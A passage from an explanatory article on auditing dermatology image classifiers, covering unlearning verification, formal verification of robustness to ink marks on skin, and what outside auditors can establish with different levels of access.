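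RUV is less good at telling partial from complete deletion. When the company removed only three quarters of the images it was asked to remove, RUV still accepted the model in 84.2% of trials for classes and 64.7% for particular images. The requests for particular images covered 10% of the data at a time, so the results are weak evidence about removing one patient's photograph. The test assumes that the auditor sees the model's true features, and nobody outside Zhou and colleagues' group appears to have repeated it yet.

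RUV would be the wrong test for a correction of the ink problem. Last-layer retraining freezes the network's features and refits its final step, and Zhou and colleagues did the same to make behavioural tests wrongly show that a whole class had been unlearned. This is deceptive if a company has promised to delete records, but it is a legitimate repair if the company has promised that ink won't affect the diagnosis. RUV would reject that repair because the features hadn't changed, so an auditor has to know which promise the company made before choosing a test.

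### Searching for a counterexample until none is left

For a promise about behaviour, the strongest kind of evidence is formal verification, in which a program proves that a statement holds for every input in a defined set. A paired test tries a few marks on each mole, whereas formal verification covers every mark in the set, including those nobody thought to try. Developers can combine it with retraining:

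1. They define a set of marked photographs and a limit, for example that ink may not change the score by more than 0.3.
2. A program searches the set for a photograph that breaks the limit.
3. If it finds one, the developers add that photograph to the training data with its correct diagnosis and retrain.
4. They repeat the search on the new model until the program proves that no photograph in the set breaks the limit.

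A small invented network shows how the search works. Let *t* be the darkness of an ink mark, from 0 for no ink to 1 for solid ink. Two of the network's units respond to the mark, with outputs *a* = max(0, *t*) and *b* = max(0, *t* − 0.5), and ink adds 3*a* − 6*b* to the score. Solid ink adds 3 − 3 = 0, so a paired test using solid ink finds no change in the score.

The program splits the problem at *t* = 0.5, where the second unit switches on. Below that point the unit is off and ink adds 3*t*, and above it ink adds 3 − 3*t*. The effect is largest at *t* = 0.5, where ink adds 1.5, five times the limit. The counterexample is therefore a half-faded mark, which clinics see when a patient washes before the appointment. If retraining changes the ink effect to 0.4*a* − 0.8*b*, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.2, which proves that the effect stays within the limit for every mark, from the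 faintest to the darkest.

Real networks are much harder to check because each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. Fifty such units give more than 10^15 cases, and image networks have far more than 50. Programs therefore often calculate a range for each unit and pass the ranges forward through the network. In the repaired example, *a* is between 0 and 1 and *b* is between 0 and 0.5, so this method puts the ink effect between −0.4 and 0.4. The limit of 0.3 does hold, but this range is too wide to prove it. Dividing the range of *t* into smaller pieces makes the estimate tighter but takes longer, so the search can end with a counterexample, a proof, or the program running out of time.

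The repair may also never finish, because retraining on one counterexample can create another. Developers should keep all the earlier counterexamples in the training set, along with enough ordinary images to protect the model's detection of melanoma. A proof about ink doesn't rule out other damage from retraining, since a model that gave every photograph the same score would satisfy the proof but couldn't tell melanoma from a harmless mole.

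### What the proof covers, and why "any ink mark" is hard to define

A proof of this kind normally starts from particular photographs. If the program succeeds on all 107 benign moles that Winkler's group photographed, the proof covers every mark in the set on those moles, but no other moles. Developers still need statistics to draw conclusions about future patients. By the formula used earlier for 107 pairs without a change, some mark in the set could still break the limit on up to 2.8% of similar moles. Alavi's certificate, by contrast, is statistical throughout and bounds the average error instead of ruling out every failure in a set.

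The proof also applies only to one exact set of weights. Any later update, however small, requires a new one.

The set itself is the harder problem. A program can't search "photographs with an ink mark" until someone turns that phrase into numbers. One simple definition blends ink into the skin, so that each pixel in a chosen area becomes

(1 − *t*) × skin colour + *t* × ink colour

where *t* runs from 0 to 1 and the ink colour can be any shade in a given range. This covers flat marks of that colour in that area. It leaves out ink that spreads along the creases of the skin, collects around hairs, shines under the dermoscope's lamp, or has rubbed off in patches. A model could satisfy the proof and still respond to all of these. The dark-corner study ran into the same difficulty, because real dark corners contained faint patterns of light that the pasted ones lacked.

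A very broad definition fails because it includes too much. If the set allows any change to any pixel outside the mole, it contains every possible ink mark, but also photographs with a second melanoma beside the mole, where a good model should raise its score. The program would return these as counterexamples, and training on them as benign would teach the model to ignore cancer. Even a patch of skin 30 pixels square can take about 10^6,500 different forms, and no formula picks out the ones a dermatologist would call ink.

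Developers could instead define the set as every picture an image generator produces when its settings vary within certain limits. This gives more realistic marks, but the proof then covers ink as the generator draws it, including any errors. It also makes the search larger, because the program has to analyse two networks together. For now, formal verification is most useful for features with a simple shape, such as a black corner or a plain ruler. For ink, it can rule out some failures and find counterexamples that testers would have missed.

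### What an outside auditor can establish

The table lists what an auditor could learn with each kind of access. Each row assumes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | Claim that a record was deleted | Claim that ink no longer affects the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Signs that the model still remembers the record, but no proof that it has forgotten | The size of the ink effect on the auditor's own photographs, within statistical limits |
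| Features and weights | Whether the features changed more for the deleted records than for matched ones | Whether the features still reveal ink, how fast the association returns, and proofs for defined sets of marks |
| Training data and logs | Whether the stated steps lead to this model and leave out the record | How many images each of the four groups contained, and whether any test images were used in training |

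An auditor who sees only a model's answers will struggle to confirm that particular records have been deleted from it, because the company controls the answers and already knows which records the auditor will ask about. Checking whether the model still relies on ink is much easier, because the auditor can photograph new patients before and after marking, so the company can't prepare answers in advance. The main risk is that the auditor tests a different version from the one the clinic uses. To rule that out, the auditor can test the clinic's own copy or compare the two files' digital fingerprints, which are short codes that change if any weight changes.

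An auditor with a copy of the model's weights can run a relearning test or search for counterexamples to look for problems that were missed with the photographs. But this doesn't solve the problem that Thudi and colleagues found, since no measurement of the weights can establish which records produced them.

Logs matter most for checking deletion, which is a claim about the model's history, but they also help in checking a correction for ink. If the images had ink labels, an auditor with the original training data could count the marked melanomas and marked benign moles in an afternoon and see where the association probably came from. The same count on the retraining set would show whether it contained enough marked benign moles. If it did, the auditor would have reason to expect the correction to work, but would still have to measure the ink effect on new photographs to find out whether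 it had.
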